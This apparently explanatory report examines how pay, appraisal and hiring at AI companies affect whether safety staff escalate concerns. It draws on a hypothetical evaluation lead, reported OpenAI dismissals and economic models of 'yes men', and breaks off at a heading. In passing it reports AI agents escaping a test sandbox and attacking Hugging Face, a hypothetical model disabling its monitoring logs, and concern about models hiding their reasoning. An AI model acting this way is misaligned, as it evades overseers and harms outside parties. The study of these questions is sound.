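# How pay, appraisal and hiring affect whether AI safety staff escalate concerns

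## What does it mean to escalate a safety concern at an AI company?

Companies that build the most capable AI models employ people to look for dangers in those models before release. For these staff, escalating a concern means taking it beyond the level where it arose, to a senior manager, a safety committee, the board, a regulator or the public. Whether they do so depends partly on how the company hires, rates and pays them, because the leaders who make those decisions are often the ones who would receive the warning.

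In a hypothetical case, an evaluation lead runs the team that tests models for dangerous behaviour at a large AI developer. Six days before a launch that the chief executive has publicly promised, her team finds that in 3 of 200 runs on a long programming task, the new model switched off the logs that let engineers see what it was doing. Her position is harder because this could be a quirk of the test or a real tendency to escape supervision. Two more weeks of testing would probably settle the matter.

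### The steps open to her

She can tell her manager, which takes five minutes. The manager can order more tests or report the problem to someone more senior, but may have a launch date to meet. The next level is the safety committee, a group of senior staff who review the test results and recommend for or against release. The board of directors is above the committee. It appoints the chief executive and can overrule him, but she would probably have to bypass the people she works for to reach it. Real companies may have more routes. A questionnaire for AI companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) lists possible recipients of a report, including a dedicated ethics officer, the chief compliance or risk officer, the legal department, human resources and an outside third party.

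Outside the company, an employee could go to a government body or the press. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate levels of disclosure, as does the law. The paper notes that US trade-secrets law exempts a whistleblower who confides a secret to a lawyer or a public official, but not one who gives it to a newspaper. A regulator can use only the powers it has, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that many of the most serious risks from advanced AI are not yet illegal.

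People tend to take these steps in order. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, reports that they usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, then try an official channel, and go to the press only after that fails. *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection of cases from AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protection of AI employees, shows the same sequence in all six of its cases with a named whistleblower. But both samples leave out many people, including those whose manager fixed the fault and those who gave up after the first conversation.

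AIWI also describes sixteen cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders went to journalists anonymously. It judges that the internal channel in these cases was missing, inadequate or itself part of the complaint. Anonymity gave the insiders only some protection. One of the cases concerns a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team reportedly built to compare leaked stories with internal messages and find out which employees had had access.

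So far the evaluation lead has only passed on information, but she can also act. If she is responsible for signing the safety report, she can decline to sign until her team has run the extra tests. If she controls the testing schedule, she can start them tonight. Management researchers use the word "voice" for speaking up at work with a suggestion or a warning. "Initiative" means acting on a problem within one's own authority without being told to.

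A safety employee takes different risks when she warns her superiors about a launch and when she refuses to sign off on it. A warning leaves the decision with her superiors, who may thank her and launch anyway. A refusal holds up the launch, and everyone knows she is responsible. If the fault turns out to be a quirk of the test, she has delayed the launch by two weeks for nothing. But leaders can't ignore a refusal as they can a warning, because someone has to overrule her and take responsibility for the decision.

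### What senior safety staff can decide

Senior safety staff are the employees who lead or advise on assessing and controlling risks from a company's models. In the invented company, and probably in most real ones, they have considerable influence over testing but much less over the launch. The evaluation lead decides which tests to run, how to interpret an unclear result and what to write about it, but she only advises on whether and when to release the model.

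David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in 2026 after more than three years, is an example of a safety employee who had a lot of influence over what the company checks and tells the public, but no veto. He helped draft its preparedness framework, the rules for testing and handling dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to the Financial Express' *'Not nearly careful enough'*. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson came to think he could not change the company's approach from inside because everything moved too fast. OpenAI disputes his account and says it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

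A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, suggests that no employee may be able to stop a release alone, because training a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and company leaders control the budget. Written commitments could constrain those leaders, but the largest AI companies have weakened key ones, according to a Future of Life Institute report that Axios describes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Where no rule determines whether a model can be released, more depends on whether someone raises a concern.

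Some employees risk much less than others by speaking up. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports on a small group of elite researchers, some of them among the best-paid and most sought-after scientists in the world, who openly clash with their executives over strategy and influence company policy. Their employers need them to build the next model. An evaluation lead may or may not have the same standing, but the fault in the logs would be equally serious in either case.

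### How hiring, ratings and pay reach her

Recruitment shaped the evaluation lead's situation before her first day. If the chief executive picked her himself, he may have picked someone who shares his view of acceptable risk, and she may feel she owes him her job. He will also pick her successor, and her team will notice what sort of person he chooses.

Appraisal is the formal or informal judgement of a safety employee's work that affects her pay, her promotion and any decision to dismiss her. Her manager writes the yearly review, and the head of product, whose launch she would delay by escalating a concern, adds a comment. Good safety work is hard to see. If she holds back a model and nothing goes wrong, the reviewers can see the late launch but not any accident the delay may have prevented. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) summarises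 a study in which engineers described a similar problem to an interviewer. They could name the safeguards they wanted, but worked under reward structures that put speed ahead of rigour. The interviewees came from technology, finance, semiconductor and research organisations, so the finding applies to the leading AI developers only by analogy.

Reward includes salary, bonuses, shares and promotion, as well as non-monetary benefits such as a place on an interesting project. Some rewards are shared by all staff, such as the gains from a launch or a rise in the company's value, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that these give employees a reason to censor themselves. The evaluation lead's two weeks would cost both her and her colleagues money.

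Shares also make it expensive to leave. Suppose the company promised her $1.6 million in shares when she joined, to vest, or become hers, evenly over four years. After eighteen months she owns $600,000 worth, and if she resigns or loses her job she gives up the other $1 million. Even vested shares have not always been safe. Sayidali and colleagues write that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of them when he left OpenAI in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported it.

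Most OpenAI staff are employed at will, according to Transformer. Under this arrangement, which is usual in the United States, an employer can dismiss someone at any time without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not one the law forbids. The law bars employers from punishing employees for certain reports, called protected disclosures, so dismissing someone for making one is illegal. But an employer that does this is unlikely to say so, because it does not have to give a reason.

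Retaliation is punishment for raising a concern. Dismissal is the most obvious form, but a poor rating, a smaller share grant or exclusion from meetings can also be retaliation. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who, in an anonymous survey, expected using official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". OpenAI (2026) promises in its Raising Concerns Policy to protect people who speak up, but it is very hard for anyone to check whether a company keeps such a promise, because that depends on its motives. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive weeks after she had objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denied, and outsiders have little means of telling who is right.

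### The pressure on AI leaders in late 2026

In a real case, on July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed an attack on its systems. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found four days later that the attackers were probably its own agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, and they had broken out of the test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the research organisation METR counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that had been exchanging messages, about 700 of which joined the attack. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an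 employee who had foreseen the attack and told a government body.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). At the end of that month, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, confirmed a wider investigation of the industry to Reuters (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord, promising to police themselves with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Investors were also watching, since OpenAI was heading for a stock-market listing (The Business Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's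 revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading developers had signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development (Fortune, 2026).

A leader under this kind of pressure may prefer that the evaluation lead never email him about a fault. If he has announced a release date, a delay will prompt questions and may alarm investors. Once she has reported the fault in writing, an investigator can also ask what he did about it.

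It can also push him the other way. In July OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after the victim had gone public. A leader who expects a fault to come out anyway would much rather hear of it six days before a launch than read about it afterwards, and a board committee or an auditor makes that exposure more likely. There are signs of this at the real companies. According to Fortune, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training, partly in response to the employees' letter. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported alarm among the staff, based on more than two dozen sources. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company may hold back releases even at a cost, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its own releases, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face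 safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some of the employees still feared that executives would put profit first. The spokespeople were talking about models, but a safety employee needs to know how the company will treat the person who brings bad news, and she will probably judge that by what happened to the last person who did.

### What AI staff have told researchers

Few studies address the question directly, and most are weak. The largest numbers come from a Movchan Agency survey, which *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October. In the survey, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting.

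The 82% figure deserves little weight. The question combined worries about safety, capability and accuracy, so an engineer who didn't challenge an inflated product claim counts the same as one who didn't report a dangerous test result. "AI workers" is also a far broader group than safety staff at the leading developers, and without a sample size or recruitment method, we can't tell whom the figure describes. Still, the answers about equity are a reason to take seriously the possibility that owning shares keeps staff from raising concerns.

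Two other surveys come closer to covering AI safety staff. The anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote suggested that AI employees either did not know of channels for their concerns or feared retaliation if they used them, but the paper includes only quotations, with the numbers to follow in a later publication. AIWI has developed a survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover what stops people from speaking up and which channels they know of. AIWI has promised a report, but no results seem to be public yet. Even if many staff responded, they would be volunteers, who may feel more strongly about the subject than their colleagues.

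An earlier interview study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), draws on 25 interviews with people who worked on AI ethics inside technology companies. It describes the risk of pushing for safeguards as falling on the individual who pushes. That fits the evaluation lead's situation reasonably well, but interviews of this kind cannot separate the effect of her share grant from that of her manager or her temperament. Doing so would require comparing how many staff speak up under different pay and appraisal terms, and nobody appears to have done this at an AI company.

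More is known about other settings. Economists have worked out when a subordinate gains by telling the boss what he wants to hear. Governments have changed how they appoint and rate officials, which lets researchers compare behaviour before and after. Aviation and nuclear power have had their own whistleblower laws for years. But these settings differ from AI companies. Civil servants do not hold shares that vest when a launch succeeds, and an airline can judge a warning against a long record of accidents, while the evaluation lead has 3 odd runs out of 200. Evidence from these settings is therefore a better guide to which way pay or appraisal influences people than to how strongly it does so at an AI company.

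## What has happened to AI staff who pressed safety concerns?

Most of the publicly known cases come from OpenAI. In the earliest, its chief scientist took his complaints to the board in 2023. In the latest, the company dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI denies ever dismissing anyone for raising a concern. The reasons it has given for dismissals are leaks, discrimination against a colleague and breaches of its rules on sensitive information, and most of the people it dismissed have disputed them.

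### The board crisis and the safety team, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, lost confidence in the chief executive, Sam Altman. He reportedly compiled a list of 20 occasions on which he believed Altman had misled executives (Transformer, *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*). According to an Atlantic article summarised in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, he also told three board members that Altman should not have "the finger on the button" for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that surpasses human ability. The directors already had doubts, partly because of a breach of the company's protocols for reviewing releases.

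The board dismissed Altman in November 2023. About 95% of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign, and he soon returned. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that Sutskever himself came to support Altman's return. Sutskever left the company in May 2024. By then Altman had regained his board seat, after an investigation found that his conduct did not require his removal. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the investigation gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew.

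Few employees will ever be in a stronger position than Sutskever, who had helped found the company and could speak directly to the directors. They removed Altman after Sutskever complained about him, but the decision was reversed because almost everyone else at the company sided with Altman. The complaint concerned Altman's honesty rather than a particular model, so the case is an imperfect guide to how a board would respond to a test result.

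In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which studied how people could supervise AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and Izmailov had also spent time on the team. Silicon reported that it was unclear what information they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner says he only showed a harmless brainstorming document to three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Researchers often show early ideas to outsiders to find mistakes, but an employer with secrets to protect can treat this as leaking.

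OpenAI may also have dismissed Aschenbrenner because of the side he took in the board crisis. He was an ally of Sutskever, and Transformer reports that he appears not to have signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI dismissed him for this, for the document or for his views on safety.

Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned a month later. He wrote in a public statement that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). According to Transformer, he had argued with the leadership about priorities for some time, and his team had struggled to get computing power although OpenAI had promised it 20% of its total. OpenAI closed the team that week and said it was integrating the group more deeply into its other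 research. Leike complained about a lack of resources, not punishment, but a safety team can't run its tests without computing power, so a company can overrule its safety staff without dismissing anyone.

### A lawsuit at xAI and a dismissed executive at OpenAI

In June 2026 Devin Kim sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over a dismissal in September 2025. A complaint contains one side's unproven allegations. A lawsuit may still reveal more than a newspaper report, because a court can order an employer to hand over managers' messages about a dismissal.

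OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026. CNN (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

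The timing fits both accounts. An executive who opposes a launch can still face complaints about her conduct, and a company that wants to get rid of a critic has a reason to take such a complaint more seriously than it otherwise would. To choose between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the evidence and know when OpenAI received it and how OpenAI had treated other employees who faced similar accusations.

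News of her dismissal came out in February, in a week of other departures. A researcher left OpenAI after two years because she feared its advertising strategy could lead to users being manipulated, according to KFGO. OpenAI also dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, whose job was to keep the company's work true to its founding purpose, and gave its leader the new title of "chief futurist", Tech Brew (2026) reported. Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter in which he wrote that it was difficult to make sure principles really guided what an organisation did, according to 10News. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, later resigned over the company's deal with the Pentagon but said publicly that she still had deep respect for Altman and the team, Gizmodo reported.

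These resignations show that people disagreed with their employers strongly enough to leave, but not whether any of them had first tried to change the decision from inside, or what answer they got.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two other employees of the company emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the company added no safeguards. The New York Times, which saw the messages, reported this in an article that DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting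 them.

People with the power to act on the concern received it in writing, with months to spare, but chose to keep to the schedule. This problem differs from retaliation because an employee who expects to be ignored has little reason to raise a concern, even if she is sure that nobody will punish her.

The attack doesn't prove that the two were right about the cause, because better monitoring might or might not have caught the agents earlier. But the attack did make the emails newsworthy. Probably nobody outside OpenAI would have heard of them if the tests had gone smoothly.

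### The dismissals of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Its reporter then named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. A later, longer Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes how the dispute developed.

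Many current models write out intermediate steps when they work on a hard problem. Staff can read this text, called the chain of thought, to see what a model was planning. OpenAI used it to investigate the Hugging Face attack. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper on why companies should keep their models' chains of thought readable. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

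In the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Balesni and some colleagues then wrote a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a senior executive and a board member. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before showing Greenblatt the text.

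When OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, Korbak argued internally that the evaluators would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and named Korbak to the team that worked with METR. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

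Wang was most worried about the speed of AI development. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that she had signed the employees' letter in July and, according to the three researchers, coined its central term, "pacing", which means slowing development so that safety work can catch up. Between them, the three had used most of the ways a safety employee can raise concerns, short of going to a regulator or leaking to the press.

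On September 1 the technology news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", and within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, whom it asked to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the chats with him were set to delete themselves. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at two o'clock, and dismissed them.

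Each of the three researchers reports a different explanation. Korbak says he heard that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but got no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the stated reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem, but didn't explain what was. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

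### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

On October 8 the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and its safety bodies. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had acted within "the working norms of the time", that they were not the source for The Information's article and that board members and top executives had known of their outside contacts. The researchers used most of the letter to ask OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve the ability to monitor its models and to let its researchers keep talking openly with the rest of the field. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that Balesni, in his own post, said he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

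OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They said they agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, had to keep its models monitorable, and that contracts with outside assessors were almost ready. They declined to discuss individual cases, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, KJZZ reports.

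OpenAI had understandable reasons to worry about leaks. The design of its models is among its most valuable secrets, and police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging its meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal. Anthropic, which gave METR's staff "employee-like access" that October, also withheld model designs because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI had also put Korbak on the METR investigation after he had argued for more access, which suggests that it was not trying to silence him at that point.

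The researchers, however, say that OpenAI put nothing in writing, and the company has not publicly said what information they mishandled. The spokeswoman said the use of Signal was unapproved but was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replies that disappearing messages are basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If he is right, many of his former colleagues have probably used them too, and it would help to know what happened to those who used them but hadn't criticised the company.

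Balesni has suggested a third explanation. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he wrote that part of him hoped it was just a badly run investigation, made worse by paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. That seems at least as plausible as a deliberate purge, because an investigator looking for a leak about model design will start with the people who discuss model design with outsiders, and here those were the people campaigning for safety.

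### What followed

Within weeks, on October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the case, led by Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked the company to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and set a deadline of November 13 for the answers. They complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, on August 31, had left out the two employees' warnings about testing.

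On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed an internal culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. The suit is about the company's testing, but a court that examines its culture may want to know what employees said and how executives answered.

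David Robinson left OpenAI by choice the same autumn. A month earlier, he had written publicly that the company was changing by the day but that he did not know whether it was changing fast enough, according to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he then blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism", in which people assume they can solve problems as they arise. He called for AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and for new science that could show whether a model will behave well when unobserved, as Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and catching bad behaviour earlier in training. Robinson describes no retaliation, and nobody seems to dispute why he left. His account is therefore easier to interpret than the dismissals, though it is still one person's judgement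 of a large company.

### When concerns changed decisions

Clear examples of an internally raised concern changing a decision are hard to find. The closest is the employees' letter of July, which reportedly contributed to the pauses in training. But the letter was public, the attack on Hugging Face had just made the danger obvious, and no company can easily fire everyone who signs a letter with 1,300 names. We can therefore infer little from it about what one evaluation lead could achieve with an email.

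Korbak pressed for access, which may also have helped bring about METR's inquiry. OpenAI allowed the investigation, and it revealed far more about the attack than the public had known. However, METR got less access than Korbak wanted, and OpenAI had its own reasons to agree, because the victim and the press were already asking questions. In October OpenAI announced that it had tried embedding researchers from METR and Redwood to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

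Successes are probably more common than this short list suggests, because nobody writes an article when a manager reads a worrying test result and orders another week of testing. OpenAI says its staff debate safety every day, often in highly critical terms, and some of those debates must affect what the company does.

### How far the cases can be trusted

The public record also leaves out failures, so published cases can't show how often AI companies punish people who escalate a concern, or how often staff stay silent. Suppose that 100 employees at a company notice a serious fault. In one version, 90 report it, managers fix the problem in 89 cases, and one person loses her job. In another, 90 keep quiet because they are afraid, nine are politely dismissed by their managers but keep their jobs, and one loses her job. A newspaper reader would see the same single job loss in both.

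These cases don't show employers' motives either, and the nature of safety work makes those motives harder to infer. Safety staff handle some of a company's most sensitive information, and many talk to outside evaluators as part of the job. They therefore have more opportunities than most employees to break confidentiality rules, and more reason to think that sharing something is justified. A company would probably dismiss some of them for leaks even if it never retaliated, and a leak would also be the most convenient reason to give for retaliatory dismissals. The pattern of dismissals at OpenAI is roughly consistent with either explanation.

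We can be more confident about the routes people used. Sutskever went to the board, Balesni says he spoke to a board member and a senior executive, and two employees emailed top executives about testing. Leaders knew of the concerns in these cases, so better channels to them would not have helped much. The difficulty was in how they responded.

### Why a disputed dismissal can still silence colleagues

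A colleague deciding whether to escalate a concern has to estimate what will happen to her if she does. OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers can change that estimate a great deal, even if the reasons for it are unclear.

Suppose the evaluation lead thinks there is a 20% chance that her company punishes people who raise concerns and an 80% chance that it tolerates them. She also thinks that a punitive company has a 30% chance of dismissing an outspoken safety researcher in a given year, while a tolerant one has a 10% chance, because tolerant companies dismiss people for real misconduct too. Then such a dismissal happens and the two sides disagree about the reason. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her company is punitive rises to

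(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.14 ≈ 43%.

She still thinks the company is probably tolerant. But if escalating her concern carries a 25% risk of dismissal at a punitive company and a 1% risk at a tolerant one, her overall risk has risen from about 6% to about 11%. If she has $1 million in unvested shares, her expected loss from speaking up has risen from $58,000 to about $113,000, although nobody has shown that the company did anything wrong.

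The figures are invented, but they show what an employer could do about the problem. If the company proved to its staff that the researcher had sold secrets to a competitor, the evaluation lead's estimate would stay near 20%, since a company would dismiss a spy whatever its attitude to criticism. A company that says only that there was a breach of trust leaves its staff to guess what happened, even if it has good reasons to say no more, such as protecting people's privacy or confidential information.

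Vagueness also widens the range of things people avoid. If OpenAI had named a particular message and the rule it broke, colleagues could avoid sending similar messages. Without that detail, a cautious employee may avoid using Signal, working with METR or posting criticism in the chat channels, because any of these might have been the offence. Korbak has asked companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. According to The Hans India, Wang fears that employees will be too scared to tell auditors what is really going on. An outside evaluator who relies on staff to explain the logs would then learn much less, even with full access to the company's systems.

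There is little direct evidence of such an effect at OpenAI. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns, but he is a party to the dispute, and sympathisers are the most likely to contact him. Two years earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at the company, according to Fortune (2024), but he was talking about publishing research on risks, not about warning managers.

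There is also some evidence that staff have not generally gone silent. The sources who described alarm inside OpenAI and Anthropic in November spoke to a reporter after the dismissals. Fear may have led some employees to take their concerns anonymously to the press rather than to their managers, which would inform the public but leave the company's own safety committee knowing less.

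## Why does being appraised by the boss discourage bad news?

Safety employees may rarely see a colleague dismissed, but they get a rating every year, often from someone whose plans their findings could upset. Two economic models from the 1990s explain how such ratings can discourage employees from giving bad news even to a boss who wants to hear it. Studies of managers support part of this explanation, though they come from restaurants, business schools and offices rather than AI companies.

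### How a rating produces "yes men"

Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that employees have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when a firm relies on subjective appraisal. In the model, the boss only has to lack a way of checking the answer for this to happen, even if he is neither vain nor intolerant. *Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the paper, explains the mechanism with the example of a boss who wants to estimate an unknown number.

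The boss of a safety team might have a rough estimate of the chance that a fault in a new model will cause harm after release, and ask an employee to investigate. Her answer will be more accurate the harder she works, but he can't see her effort, and nobody will learn the true figure before her review. He can only compare her answer with his own estimate, so he pays her more the closer she comes to it.

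This works as long as she has no idea what he thinks. His estimate is a rough reading of the truth, so her best way of landing near it is to find the truth herself. A simplified formula shows what changes once she learns something about his opinion. Suppose her pay is

base pay − k × (her figure − his figure)²

where k measures how strongly her pay depends on agreement. The report that earns her the most, on average, is her best forecast of his figure. Say her tests point to a 12% risk, but he remarked in a meeting that he would put it at about 4%. If she is sure he meant it, she reports 4%. If she treats the remark as a hint and gives it the same weight as her tests, she reports 8%.

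The boss now has two figures, 4% and 8%, and thinks two people have independently reached similar conclusions. If he averages them, he gets 6%. With her honest figure, the average would have been 8%, and he would have noticed that they disagreed. He can't easily correct for her shading, because he doesn't know how much weight she gave to his remark. She may also spend time finding out what he thinks instead of running tests. If he compares her report with her colleagues' reports, she has the same reason to find out what they are going to write.

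### What flatter pay achieves

Setting k to zero removes the temptation, because she earns the same whether she writes 4% or 12%. But she also earns the same if she skips half the tests, and rewarding accuracy was meant to prevent that. Prendergast concludes that a firm may still do best to give up incentive pay to keep its employees honest.

A smaller cut can also help if the employee dislikes misreporting. Suppose she found 12%, would be paid most for reporting 8%, and gives honesty and pay equal weight. She reports 10%. If the company cuts the weight of agreement in her pay to a third of what it was, she reports 11%. The cut also reduces effort, by an amount that depends on why people work hard. Many safety researchers care about the result and about their standing among other researchers, so flat pay would probably reduce diligence less in an AI company's safety team than in its sales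 team.

Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, reached a similar conclusion about supervisors who favour the people they like. They expect firms to make pay less sensitive to performance, allocate rewards by bureaucratic rules and tie wages to jobs. A firm could instead have senior managers check each supervisor's decisions, but this can create yes-men too, because supervisors then have a reason to agree with the senior managers. Some high-risk industries go further and don't let managers appraise the safety staff who check them.

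Prendergast also expects firms to become more centralised when staff want to conform. A boss who can't rely on what staff tell them has less reason to delegate. At an AI company, this would move decisions away from the people who ran the tests.

Overcoming Bias points out a puzzle in the model. A boss who wants an independent answer should hide his opinion until the report is in, yet real bosses with yes-men around them usually make their views plain. One explanation is that the boss's own boss judges him in the same way. He looks incompetent if his subordinates disagree with him, so he makes sure they know what he thinks. Even a chief executive has investors and customers to impress. This explanation fits the AI companies of late 2026 quite well, because a chief executive who has publicly promised a launch date has already told his staff that he considers the risk acceptable.

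Another critique, *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'* (2001), argues that the problem lies in government rather than private companies, because firms full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. Companies do lose money when their mistakes hurt sales. But a fault that causes serious harm in one release out of fifty may not show up for years, and until then the company that launched on time looks better managed than the one that waited.

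### What a warning has to pay

In Prendergast's model, the employee earns more by agreeing with her boss. Many rewards depend on results instead, such as a bonus for a successful launch. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) models how such rewards affect warnings. The employer first sets the pay, and the employee then decides how hard to work, which the employer can't see. Partway through the project, she privately learns how likely it is to succeed. She reports this, truthfully or not, and the employer decides whether to cancel the project.

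Suppose an employee gets a bonus of 100 if her project succeeds and nothing if it fails, and she learns that the chance of success is only 20%. If she keeps quiet, her expected bonus is 20. A warning that ends the project takes this away, so her employer must pay her at least 20 to make the warning worth giving.

The size of the payment for a warning also determines who speaks up. If a warning pays 20, an employee who sees a 35% chance of success stays silent, because she expects to earn 35 that way, while one who sees a 5% chance speaks up and takes the 20. In the best contract Levitt and Snyder found, an employee earns most for success, less for an honest warning that ends the project, and least for a failure she didn't predict. A company that rewards launches and pays nothing for warnings will hear only from employees who are certain of failure or have some other reason to speak.

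### Why an employer may not want every warning

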